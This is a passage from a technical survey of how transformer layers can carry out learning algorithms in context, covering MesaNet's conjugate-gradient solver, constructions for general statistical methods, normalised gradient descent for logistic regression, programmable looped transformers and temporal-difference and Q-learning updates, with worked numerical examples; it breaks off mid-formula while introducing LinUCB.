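An earlier version of the layer, from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), updated the inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula. This is the algorithm of Akyürek and colleagues' second construction, carried out token by token in one layer instead of through a deep stack. Without fading, it can be written as

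F_t = F_(t−1) + (v_t − F_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ (H_t + Λ)⁻¹,

which is the delta rule with a preconditioner computed from all the keys so far. But fading divides the old inverse by λ_t at every token, which can make it grow without bound, and the penalty fades away along with the old tokens. The formula also has to process the tokens in order, which is slow on modern chips. At about 400 million parameters, the older version took roughly ten times as long to train, and its perplexity was about 23 per cent higher.

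von Oswald and colleagues therefore solve (H_t + Λ) q* = q_t separately for each token with the conjugate gradient method. This classical solver chooses a series of search directions so that later steps do not undo earlier ones, and its step count grows roughly with √κ. Each step needs one product of H_t with a vector p. That product is Σ_i c_i k_i (k_iᵀ p), which is linear attention with the keys in place of the values, so existing fast code can compute it for many tokens at once.

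Storing H_t as well as G_t doubles the layer's memory but adds less than 1 per cent to the memory of the whole model. With the 30 solver steps used in training, a layer needs about 30 times as many arithmetic operations as linear attention with fading. Text generation speed remained competitive with that of other recurrent layers, because reading memory takes more time than arithmetic.

To keep the solver stable, the layer scales all keys and queries to length 1, keeps Λ above 0.25 and runs the solver with 32-bit numbers, while most of the network uses bfloat16. Long runs of the same token, such as spaces in code, caused trouble because they repeatedly add the same outer product to H_t. The layer therefore caps λ_t at 0.9975 for tokens written at full strength, which limits the sum from a constantly repeated key to 400.

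A layer can store a similar matrix without solving a regression. *Higher-order Linear Attention* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the sum of k_i k_iᵀ, but multiplies the query vector by this matrix instead of by its inverse. This strengthens the directions that are common among the keys, whereas the Mesa layer compensates for how common they are.

The models in the main comparison had about one billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens of text. They had the same architecture except for the sequence layer, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each model. MesaNet had lower average perplexity than the other models with a single type of recurrent layer, and about the same as a softmax transformer. The table shows average scores on three groups of tests. The reasoning tests are those on which models do better when they can attend to more of the text.

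| Sequence layer | Reasoning over longer text | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention with fading | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| Mesa | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

The exact solution gives a modest but fairly consistent advantage over a single gradient step, but it still trails softmax attention by more than ten points on recall. A plausible reason is that even the best linear map from 128-dimensional keys can store only 128 independent pairs without error, while softmax attention keeps every token. MesaNet predicted better than the softmax transformer early in a text and worse later, which fits this explanation.

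The solver often needs fewer than 30 steps. In almost every layer, one or two heads had a condition number that grew with sequence length, while it stayed low in the others. Reducing the number of steps equally for all heads mainly hurt predictions late in the sequence. When the solver instead stopped once its relative error fell below 10⁻⁴, the model performed as well as before with an average of about nine steps.

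## General statistical procedures

For squared error, the derivative of the loss is the prediction minus the label, so linear attention can keep it up to date by subtraction. Most other statistical methods lack this property. Logistic regression has a nonlinear derivative, and the Lasso penalty, which favours weights with many zeros, has a kink at zero. *Transformers as Statisticians*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, covers these methods with a single design. Every token stores a copy of the weights, and several attention heads together approximate the derivative. In some later constructions, a fixed network runs whatever algorithm the prompt describes, but these networks must be much larger, and we learn less from them about any particular algorithm.

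### A gradient step for a general loss

Take labels that are single numbers and write the weights as a column vector w. Let ℓ(s, y) be the loss for a prediction s = wᵀx, and ℓ′ its derivative with respect to s. The gradient step is then

w ← w − (η/N) Σ_i ℓ′(wᵀx_i, y_i) x_i.

In the construction, token i holds (x_i, y_i, w, 1, t_i), where t_i is 1 for context examples and 0 for the query. All tokens start with w = 0. Attention uses max(0, a)/N in place of the softmax, a choice that Bai and colleagues make for technical convenience. They approximate the derivative by a sum of such functions,

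ℓ′(s, y) ≈ Σ_m c_m max(0, a_m s + b_m y + u_m),

and assign one head to each term. Head m works as follows:

- The query vector of the token that receives the update is (a_m w, b_m, u_m).
- The key of example i is (x_i, y_i, 1), so the score is a_m wᵀx_i + b_m y_i + u_m.
- The value is −η c_m x_i, which the head adds to the part of the token that stores w.

The sum of the outputs over heads and examples is one approximate gradient step. Every token performs the same calculation, so the copies of w stay identical. The marker t_i lets the heads push the query token's score below zero, so that taking the maximum with zero removes it. After L such layers, one more layer with two heads computes the prediction as max(0, wᵀx) − max(0, −wᵀx).

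The approximation is exact if the derivative is piecewise linear. Squared error needs two heads, because s − y = max(0, s − y) − max(0, y − s). The Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers, also has a piecewise linear derivative. It is r = s − y, cut off at −1 and 1, which equals max(0, r + 1) − max(0, r − 1) − 1. In the running example with w = 0, the three heads give the following values.

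| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (prediction minus label) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Head 1: max(0, r + 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head 2: max(0, r − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 3: constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative (head 1 − head 2 − head 3) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With η = 1, the new weights are (2/3, 0). With the squared error, they were (1, 0), because the first example's residual of 2 counted in full.

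### How errors build up

When the heads only approximate the derivative, each layer adds a small error to w. If the approximation is off by at most ε and no input is longer than B_x, this error is at most ηεB_x. Bai and colleagues prove that the total error after k layers is at most kηεB_x if the loss is convex and η is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature.

An exact gradient step on a convex loss never moves two weight vectors further apart. In a direction with curvature λ, the step multiplies their difference by 1 − ηλ, which lies between −1 and 1. Errors from earlier layers therefore don't grow, and each layer only adds its own. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the earlier errors also shrink. With η equal to 1 divided by the largest curvature, the total error never exceeds the condition number κ times the error of one layer, however deep the network is.

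A non-convex loss has directions of negative curvature, where the step pushes the two vectors apart. With a curvature of −0.1 and η = 1, an error grows by 10 per cent per layer and is about 2,000 times as large after 80 layers.

### The size of the networks

The table lists the sizes that Bai and colleagues prove sufficient. B_w is twice the largest allowed length of the solution, β is the largest curvature of the squared error, and g_max is the steepest slope of the function g, explained below. The last column is for κ = 10, β = B_x = B_w = 1 and ε = 0.01.

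| Procedure | Layers | Heads per layer | Layers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | ⌈2κ ln(B_x B_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1 | at most 3 | 80 |
| Generalised linear models | ⌈2κ ln(g_max B_x B_w/ε)⌉ + 1 | about 1/ε² | 66 (logistic) |
| Lasso | ⌈β B_w²/ε⌉ + 1 | 2 | 101 |
| L gradient steps on a two-layer network | 2L | depends on the accuracy | |

For ridge regression, two heads compute the residuals, which leaves one for the penalty. The penalty λ also reduces the number of layers needed, because the condition number κ becomes (β + λ)/(α + λ), where α and β are the smallest and largest curvatures of the squared error. With curvatures from 0.01 to 1, a penalty of 0.1 lowers κ from 100 to 10. The depth formula somewhat overestimates the number of layers needed, since the simple bound for gradient descent with a single step size gives about half as many.

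A generalised linear model passes s = wᵀx through a function g, such as the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the derivative of its loss with respect to s is g(s) − y. The figure of 1/ε² heads comes from a general theorem about approximating smooth functions, and it would mean thousands of heads for ε = 0.01. This looks like far more than logistic regression needs. Eleven line segments approximate the logistic curve between −5 and 5 to within 0.01, so about a dozen heads should achieve that accuracy, and the number should grow only in proportion to 1/√ε.

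The Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Attention takes the gradient step on the squared error, and the MLP then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. The MLP needs at most 2d hidden units for this. The depth grows like 1/ε instead of ln(1/ε) because the theorem does not assume positive curvature in every direction. The theorem guarantees that the loss is close to its minimum, but not that the weights are close to the correct ones.

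*Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) uses the same thresholding step for a task other than prediction. The solver estimates a matrix that describes which variables influence which others, and it has to avoid circular influences. A network with fixed weights reproduces each iteration of the solver exactly, including the term that penalises cycles. But the network uses linear attention and MLPs that can multiply two parts of a token together, an operation that standard MLPs can only approximate.

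Each step of gradient descent on a two-layer neural network takes two transformer layers, because the derivative depends on the network's output, which the transformer has to compute first. The loss is not convex, so errors can grow exponentially with the transformer's depth, and the guarantee is much weaker than for convex losses.

Bai and colleagues also estimate how many training prompts a network needs to perform as well as their constructions. For linear regression in d dimensions with n training prompts, the excess error contains a term of order √(κ²d²/n). With κ = 10 and d = 20, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about four million prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss.

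### Choosing a method from the data

Bai and colleagues also construct two ways for a network to choose which statistical method to use, without any instruction in the prompt.

One way to choose among methods is to validate them after they have run. Markers in the tokens split the context into training and validation parts. The network runs K methods in parallel on the training part, for example ridge regression with K different penalties, and three further layers compare their errors on the validation part. The output is a weighted average of the methods whose validation error is close to the lowest. In the running example, the first two examples could be used for training and the third for validation. Least squares gives the weights (2, −1) and correctly predicts the third label as 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 gives (1, −1/2) and predicts 1/2, so the network would choose least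 squares.

Validation addresses noise that varies between prompts, which GD++ could not handle. It does not compute the optimal mixture of ridge solutions, but for K possible noise levels its expected error exceeds the optimum by at most an amount of order (ln K/N)^(1/3). Prompts have to be 1,000 times as long to make this bound ten times smaller.

Alternatively, the network can test the data first. To choose between regression and classification, it can check whether every label is 0 or 1. It averages over the labels a function that equals 1 at these two values and falls to zero within a short distance on either side. The function has two triangular peaks, each a sum of three max(0, a) terms, so one layer with six heads computes the average exactly. If the average is 1, the network uses logistic regression. The labels in the running example are 2, −1 and 1, which give an average of 1/3,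 so the network would use least squares.

In 2023 Bai and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer on 20-dimensional regression prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. At every prompt length up to 40 examples, its error nearly matched that of ridge regression with the best penalty for the prompt's noise level. With 20 examples, its error was lower than that of ridge regression with any single penalty used for both noise levels. Networks trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other. Another network, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, came close to least squares on the regression prompts and to logistic regression on the classification prompts.

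These results show that one network can adapt to the type of data, but not that it runs several methods and compares them. A network that approximates the optimal mixture directly would have the same errors. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) uses a stricter definition of algorithm selection. The preferred solver must change with the process that generated the data while the form of the prompt stays the same. The preference must also survive irrelevant changes and respond to targeted changes in the network's activations.

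### Logistic regression with ordinary softmax attention

For one classification loss, a single softmax head can take an exact step. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use labels of 1 and −1 and multiply each input by its label, z_i = y_i x_i. A weight vector w classifies example i correctly if wᵀz_i is positive. The exponential loss and its gradient are

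L(w) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(−wᵀz_i),

∇L(w) = −(1/N) Σ_i exp(−wᵀz_i) z_i.

Dividing the gradient by the loss turns the exponentials into softmax weights:

w − α ∇L(w)/L(w) = w + α Σ_i softmax_i(−wᵀz_i) z_i.

The context tokens contain the z_i, and another token contains w. That token has query −w, the keys are the z_i, and the values are α z_i. Each layer then carries out one step of normalised gradient descent with no approximation error. The softmax's divisor, which changed the algorithm in an unwanted way in regression, supplies the normalisation here.

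The strict logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−wᵀz_i)), doesn't simplify like this. Zhang and Cao use "logistic regression" for both losses, a convention in the theoretical literature, because the two behave alike when the examples are well classified.

The exponential loss and its gradient both approach zero as the classification improves, so ordinary steps become very short. Normalisation prevents this by dividing the gradient by the loss. The softmax gives the most weight to the examples that w classifies least clearly. If some w classifies all examples correctly, the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest wᵀz_i as large as possible for weights of a given length. Zhang and Cao show that after L layers the distance from this direction is at most of order ln N/(αL).

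As a small test, we can replace the labels in the running example with their signs. The vectors z_i are then (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and the maximum-margin direction is (2, −1), the same as that of the hidden weights.

| Layers (α = 1) | Weights | Second entry divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (1.17, −0.24) | −0.20 |
| 3 | (1.65, −0.50) | −0.31 |
| 4 | (2.10, −0.76) | −0.36 |
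| Limit | direction of (2, −1) | −0.50 |

Zhang and Cao also analyse a single layer trained from zero weights to imitate one step of plain gradient descent, starting at a random w of length 1. The inputs are Gaussian with variance σ², and the prompts contain at least on the order of d² examples. Throughout training, the layer's matrices depend on only two numbers, a step size and a factor that rescales the inputs. If the plain step has size α, these numbers converge to values close to α exp(σ²/2) and 1. The trained layer therefore takes a normalised step, although its training examples came from plain gradient descent.

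Zhang and Cao interpret this as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms other than the one they learn from. A simpler explanation is that one softmax head always divides by the sum of its weights, so this layer could not take a plain step. For random w and many examples, the loss is also almost constant, at about exp(σ²/2). The two kinds of step then differ by a nearly fixed factor, the same one found in training.

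The theorem about repeating the trained layer is more informative, because plain and normalised descent differ more as the loss falls. After L loops, the error in the direction of the hidden weights is at most of order ln N/(αL) + d/N, up to logarithms in the second term. The bound also holds for many non-Gaussian inputs, but it assumes labels without noise. A mislabelled example could receive nearly all the attention, because the exponential loss grows quickly for examples on the wrong side.

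This construction has the smallest layers of any of the constructions for classification. Bai and colleagues' layers work for more loss functions but need many attention heads. Giannou and colleagues' Newton method takes fewer steps but needs extremely wide MLPs.

### Transformers as general-purpose computers

A network can be designed to run programs, which avoids designing new weights for each algorithm. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) divides the input sequence into commands, memory and a scratchpad. Each position has a binary code of 1s and −1s for its number, which other tokens can store as a pointer. A program counter contains the pointer to the next command.

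To read from memory, the scratchpad uses a pointer as its query vector. In a sequence of 1,024 positions, the codes have 10 entries, so the matching position scores 10 and all others at most 8. Because keys and queries use the same matrix, the scratchpad also attends to itself. It therefore receives the average of its old content and the content it needs, and the MLP doubles this average and subtracts the old content.

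A looped transformer can act as a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different command if the result is zero or negative. With enough memory, this instruction can express any computer program. The network has nine layers with two heads and executes one command per loop, so a longer program needs more loops but not more layers. Extended versions with at most 13 layers invert matrices or train a small neural network by backpropagation. Bandit and control algorithms are also programs, so in principle such a machine could run them too.

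The width grows with the number of bits per integer plus the logarithm of the sequence length. The softmax can select a single position if the scores are multiplied by ln(n³/ε), where n is the number of positions and ε is the error. This factor is about 35 for 1,024 positions and ε = 10⁻⁶. Arbitrary loss functions require additional width, which grows polynomially with the accuracy. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues warn against applying the result to language models, since their method of constructing weights is unrelated to training.

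In 2023 Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a transformer that contains a smaller transformer and fine-tunes it during a single forward pass. By approximating parts of the calculation, they simulated an inner model of 125 million parameters with an outer model of fewer than two billion. The outer model is less than 16 times the size of the inner one, a modest ratio compared with most constructions for general algorithms.

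### Algorithms written in the prompt

More recent constructions use an ordinary forward pass instead of the loop that the programmable computer needs, and they put a description of the algorithm in the prompt as numbers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that two layers of softmax attention with fixed weights can imitate any single attention head whose weight matrices appear in the prompt. The heads of the first layer use these matrices to approximate the keys, queries and values that the target head would compute, and the second layer performs ordinary attention with them. The same two layers can therefore run a different algorithm when the prompt contains different matrices.

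This construction needs large tokens and many attention heads. Each token contains its own data, two copies of all three weight matrices and a position code with one entry per token. With 20 tokens, 24 data entries per token and square weight matrices, each token has 3,500 entries in total. The first layer approximates each dot product by a staircase function, and finer steps need more heads. If the dot products span a range of 2 and the allowed error is 0.01, the formula gives 23 heads for each of the three matrices' 72 rows, or 1,656 heads.

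In the accompanying experiment, Hu and colleagues trained such networks to imitate an attention head, and the squared error fell from 3.47 with one head to 0.69 with 12. That supports the trend but falls far short of arbitrary precision. In another test, a frozen network imitated linear regression, ridge regression and the Lasso, but the prompt already contained the regression weights, so the network only had to apply them to the inputs. A further test on real data did not provide the weights.

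The 2025 version of the paper also states that a single attention layer can perform linear regression, but the wording allows the layer's weights to depend on the examples, in which case the layer could simply store the solution. The result for a gradient step is stronger because the same weights work for all inputs in a given range. The version published in 2026 emphasises functions of wᵀx − y, the form that appears in such a step, and Hu and colleagues restrict the universality claim to algorithms that a single softmax attention layer can implement.

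*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) encodes a whole neural network in the prompt, and a fixed transformer runs it by generating tokens. The number of prompt tokens is at most the sum of the ranks of the network's weight matrices, so three matrices of rank 64 take up to 192 tokens. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer can also execute combinations of simpler prompt programs. However, *DeepThink* (2026) points out that the designer must specify the class of functions, the accuracy and the maximum length of the combinations before fixing the transformer's weights.

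### What generality takes away

We can infer little about a network's weights from its ability to imitate every algorithm in a large class. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) makes this precise for transformers without MLPs. It constructs a fixed network that exactly reproduces any transformer with a given number of heads and layers, if the input embedding (the matrix that maps inputs to tokens) encodes the target's weights. It also proves that a network with random weights can do the same with probability 1 if its tokens are wide enough.

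The required width depends strongly on the number of heads. For a target with six layers, 512 entries per token and 64 entries per head, tokens with 3,584 entries are enough if each layer has one head. With eight heads per layer, the formula gives about 173 million entries, because the construction reserves space for every possible path through the heads. Some exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that reproduces the target's attention weights, although the proven lower bound is much smaller.

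Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, obtain a similar result for one layer of softmax attention. They compute a prompt that makes the attention scores of a random network match a Gaussian kernel. The network's output is then the kernel smoother described earlier, which can approximate any function of moderate smoothness. They conclude that pretraining is optional in this sense, but someone still has to solve a set of linear equations outside the network to find the prompt for each function.

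The least-squares constructions are more informative than the universal ones because they are narrower. Proposition 1 requires a specific relation between keys, queries and values, so researchers can check whether a trained layer has it. A universal construction rules out almost nothing, since random networks satisfy it too. It also requires prompts that contain weight matrices or specially computed vectors, whereas prompts for in-context learning usually contain only examples.

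*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces the visible symbols. Three classes of algorithm came close to the models' predictions, but none matched them under all 75 settings. Transformers can implement all three classes, so the existence of constructions could not decide between them. The researchers had to examine the models' activations, and found that the internal representations changed with the type of sequence. Some earlier layers contained information that an algorithm would need, but the later computation did not use it.

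## Reinforcement learning updates

In regression, the prompt contains the correct label for every example, but reinforcement learning has no such labels. An agent moves between states, receives a reward at each step, and has to work out which states lead to good rewards later. A reward that arrives k steps from now is weighted by γ^k, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the γ in GD++. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, and it depends on the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Policy evaluation means estimating these values for a fixed policy.

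### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, replaces the missing label with an estimate. Suppose the estimated value of a state with features x is wᵀx. Transition i leads from a state with features x_i to one with features x_i′ and gives the reward r_i. The value of the first state should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the second, so the error is

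δ_i = r_i + γ wᵀx_i′ − wᵀx_i.

Averaged over N transitions, the update to the weights is

Δw = (η/N) Σ_i δ_i x_i.

The TD update looks like a least-squares step with the label r_i + γ wᵀx_i′, but this label depends on the weights. TD ignores that dependence when computing the step, so it is called a semi-gradient method.

For example, suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, while B gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A, with γ = 0.5. The true values satisfy v(A) = 1 + 0.5 v(B) and v(B) = 0.5 v(A), so they are 4/3 and 2/3. Let the features be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so that w lists the two values, and let the context contain each transition once. The first TD step with η = 1 gives (0.5, 0), because only A has an error. In the second step, B's error is 0.5·0.5 = 0.25, because B leads to A and A's estimate is now 0.5. The estimates become (0.75, 0.125).

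In general, a TD step is not the gradient of any fixed loss. Suppose three states form a one-way loop, from A to B to C and back to A. The update to A's value depends on B's value, because A leads to B, but the update to B's value does not depend on A's. If the updates were the gradient of a smooth loss, these two dependencies would be equal. They are equal in a two-state loop, so TD is gradient descent on a quadratic in that case. A network that carries out TD therefore runs an iterative learning rule, but not gradient descent in the strict sense.

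### TD with linear attention

The TD error is linear in w, just like a regression residual, and this is all that the stacking argument needs. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use it to run one TD step per layer. Each context token is (x_i, γx_i′, r_i), and the query token is (x, 0, 0), where x belongs to the state whose value the network has to estimate. The matrices, with one block for each part of the token, are

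W_Kᵀ W_Q = [−Cᵀ, Cᵀ, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0],

P W_V = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1].

With C = ηI, the score of tokens i and j is η x_iᵀ(γx_j′ − x_j), and the value is the content of token i's label slot. A general matrix C acts as a preconditioner.

The label slot of a context token starts with the reward r_j, which is the TD error for w = 0. Suppose that after some layers it holds the TD error for the current w. The next layer adds

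(η/N) Σ_i δ_i x_iᵀ(γx_j′ − x_j) = Δwᵀ(γx_j′ − x_j),

which is exactly how much the TD error changes when w becomes w + Δw. The query token has no next state, so its slot changes by −Δwᵀx and always holds minus the current value estimate.

In the attention score, the query contains both the current and the next state, but the key contains only the current one. If the key is also x_i − γx_i′, the layer takes a true gradient step on the squared TD errors, which is called the residual gradient method. The layer is then the same as in Proposition 1, with x_i − γx_i′ as the inputs and the rewards as the labels. The table compares the two methods on the two-state loop.

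| Layers | TD errors in the label slots | Values of A and B with TD | Values with residual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.313, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.125 | 0.563, −0.094 |
| 3 | 0.219, 0.203 | 0.906, 0.25 | 0.664, −0.004 |
| Limit | 0, 0 | 1.333, 0.667 | 1.333, 0.667 |

The first residual-gradient step lowers the value of B, which is already too low, because lowering it also reduces the error at A. In the slowest direction, each TD layer leaves 75 per cent of the error, and each residual-gradient layer leaves 87.5 per cent. TD slows as the discount γ approaches 1. In this loop, it takes about 16 layers to reduce the error to one per cent of its initial value when γ = 0.5, and about 90 when γ = 0.9.

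Two other variants need only small changes. TD(λ) also passes each error back to earlier states, giving less weight to more distant ones. Wang and colleagues obtain it by replacing the attention mask with a triangular matrix of powers of λ. The standard algorithm multiplies the weight by γλ at each step, so the mask should contain powers of γλ instead. Average-reward TD has no discount and subtracts the average reward so far from each reward. It requires a second attention head and an extra memory entry in every token.

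Wang and colleagues ran the construction with 15 layers on 300 random tasks, and its error fell as the context grew. In 2024, they also trained networks from scratch on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which the agent moves along a line of states one or two places at a time. They trained the networks with TD, so the network's estimate for one state formed part of the target for the state before it. The training data did not include the intermediate steps of an algorithm. After 4,000 tasks, the weights of a three-layer looped network closely matched the construction up to scale, although every entry had been free to change. Networks with two and four loops gave the same result, and none of the networks learned residual gradient.

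With a single layer, training produced simpler weights whose scores ignore the next state. These are enough for the first step because every value starts at zero. TD did not emerge when all tasks shared the same transition probabilities or the same features, plausibly because the network could then store part of the answer in its weights. The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiments. It shows that, for one layer, once the weights are in a family that includes this solution, the average training update keeps them there. It does not show that training reaches the family.

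### TD with softmax attention

*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for softmax attention. The linear version computes the change in a TD error from a single dot product with γx_j′ − x_j. This fails with softmax because the exponential of a difference is not the difference of two exponentials, so the softmax layer must update the current state's value and the next state's value separately.

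Each context token stores the features x_j, the reward r_j, the discounted value of the next state and the value of the current state. The last two entries start at zero and serve as memory. Both heads use the dot products of the features as scores. Their value projection adds the reward to the discounted next value and subtracts the current value, which gives the TD error. The first head adds the following change to the current value:

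v(s_j) ← v(s_j) + Σ_i δ_i softmax_i(x_iᵀx_j).

Every state's value thus changes by an average of the TD errors that gives more weight to errors from similar states, as in kernel smoothing. Xie and colleagues call the method weighted softmax TD. The second head computes the same changes, multiplies them by γ and moves them back by one token. Each transition's next state is the starting state of the following transition, so each token receives the change in its own next state's value.

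Standard attention has no such shift after the softmax. Xie and colleagues show that one head followed by a fixed shift of the memory row is equivalent. A standard second head could also work if each token contained the next state's features, as in Wang and colleagues' prompt, because the head could use those features as its query vector.

In the two-state loop, each state has an attention score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so 73 per cent of its attention goes to itself. The estimates are (0.73, 0.27) after one layer and (1.05, 0.45) after two. Some of A's reward initially goes to B only because the attention is spread out, but this does not affect the limit, where both TD errors are zero.

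Xie and colleagues repeated the 15-layer test with softmax attention, again on 300 random tasks with weights set by hand. The error fell as the context got longer. This supports the construction but doesn't show what weights training would produce.

### The contraction condition

The convergence theorem requires every state to put more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on itself. This threshold comes from a worst-case bound on the error after one layer, which is 2(1 − m) + γ times the previous error, where m is the smallest share of attention that any state puts on itself. The multiplier is less than 1 only when m exceeds (1 + γ)/2. If m exceeds this threshold by at least c, each layer reduces the error to at most 1 − c times its previous size, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N.

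With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 95 per cent. For two equally frequent states with one-hot features, like A and B, a score gap g gives a share of e^g/(e^g + 1), so g must exceed ln 19 (about 2.94). The constructed weights give a gap of only 1. Larger problems need larger gaps, such as 5.1 for ten equally frequent states and 7.5 for a state that accounts for one per cent of all visits. Multiplying the scores by a constant can widen the gap enough, but the attention then hardly generalises from one state to another. The guarantee therefore mainly covers cases where the method nearly keeps a separate estimate for every state.

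The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two-state loop fails it even with γ = 0.5, where the threshold is 75 per cent, yet each layer at least halves the error. With γ = 0.9 and the same attention, each layer leaves at most 90 per cent of the error. The theorem's estimate of the depth needed is also pessimistic. With γ = 0.9, c cannot exceed 0.05, so the theorem guarantees only that 15 layers remove about half of the initial error.

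### What the result on global minimisers covers

Xie and colleagues also prove that their weights minimise a training loss, which is the size of the average TD update to the network's own weights. The proof covers looped networks in which only three numbers in the value projection and one matrix in the scores can vary, and it assumes that the contraction condition holds for every training task. Under these assumptions, the loss at the constructed weights approaches zero as first the context length and then the depth go to infinity. The weights are therefore optimal in the limit, because the loss can't be negative.

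This does little to explain why training would produce these weights in particular. If a network's value estimates become exact, its expected TD error is zero in every state, and the loss goes to zero as long as the gradients stay bounded. Any accurate method of policy evaluation would therefore minimize the loss. According to Xie and colleagues, Wang, Chandra and Zhang had already proved a global optimality result for linear attention in a 2025 paper.

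The experiments provide more direct evidence. Xie and colleagues trained three looped softmax layers on random versions of Boyan's chain, using masks to keep the layers from overwriting the features and rewards. The value projection learned positive coefficients for the reward and the next value and a negative one for the current value, and the score matrix became nearly diagonal. But the published matrices come from the checkpoints that most resembled the construction, so they may overstate how closely trained layers match it. The theorem probably does not apply to these tasks, because the discount is 0.9 and the features have only four entries, drawn between −1 and 1, so with plain dot products a state's score with itself averages only 4/3.

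### Updating the weights that choose actions

An agent can use TD to choose actions if it estimates a value for each combination of state and action. SARSA is the version of TD that updates these estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value, so updating the estimates changes its policy and produces new data.

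Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, carry out a SARSA update in one layer of linear attention. The context tokens are the same as in Wang and colleagues' prompt, except that the features describe a state and an action together. Another token contains (1, w). Its score with context token i is

r_i + γ wᵀx_i′ − wᵀx_i,

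the TD error, and the value is ηx_i. Huang and colleagues' construction for generated tokens divides the work between score and value in the same way. The output is the new weight vector, which the agent uses to collect the next transitions. These go back into the layer together with the new weights.

The same layer can perform an actor-critic update, in which a second weight vector describes the policy and the TD errors adjust both vectors. The prompt must include how each chosen action's log-probability changes with the policy weights, so the nonlinear part of the algorithm is computed beforehand. When Liang and Lai supplied only the raw features, the trained layer could not recover the exact update.

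They trained the layer to reproduce the teacher's update on 5,000 random problems with nine states and four actions. The relevant trained weights had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the constructed ones. On 100 new problems, the layer's returns closely followed those of SARSA and actor-critic. They also prove that training converges to the constructed weights if it starts close enough to them. Their experiment is a less demanding test than Wang and colleagues', because the training targets already contain the result of the update. When they tried other kinds of attention, two heads that use max(0, a) matched the teacher, but a single softmax head did not.

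Q-learning is harder to construct because linear attention can't compute a maximum. Its target uses the best available next action instead of the one the agent took, which lets the agent learn from data generated by a poor policy. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) uses one softmax layer to choose the action and one linear layer to update the weights. The prompt contains an additional candidate token for every possible action in every next state, so 20 transitions with four actions require 101 tokens in total. A mask lets each transition attend only to its own candidates. The attention scores are the candidates' estimated values divided by a temperature τ, so the softmax layer returns an average of the candidates' features, weighted towards the best action.

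For example, if two actions have values of 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.962 with τ = 0.2 and 0.997 with τ = 0.1, compared with a true maximum of 1. In general, the error shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

Lowering the temperature τ slows training. Near the constructed weights, the number of training steps can grow like 1/τ⁵, so halving the temperature can multiply it by 32. Mo and colleagues trained each model on 46.4 million tasks to imitate the softened update. With τ = 0.2, the model learned roughly the right scale for the scores, 1/τ = 5, and almost always preferred the same action as ordinary Q-learning. In a smaller version with a fixed training budget, the learned scale was below 1/τ at low temperatures. The convergence theory covers only this smaller version, and only when training starts near a solution.

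### Exploration and planning

In these experiments on control, the agent explores by sometimes choosing an action at random. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, construct networks for algorithms that explore deliberately. They begin with linear bandits, problems without changing states in which the expected reward is a linear function of the chosen action's features a. The LinUCB algorithm estimates the weights ŵ by ridge regression and gives every action the score

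aᵀŵ + c √(aᵀ (λI + Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹ a),

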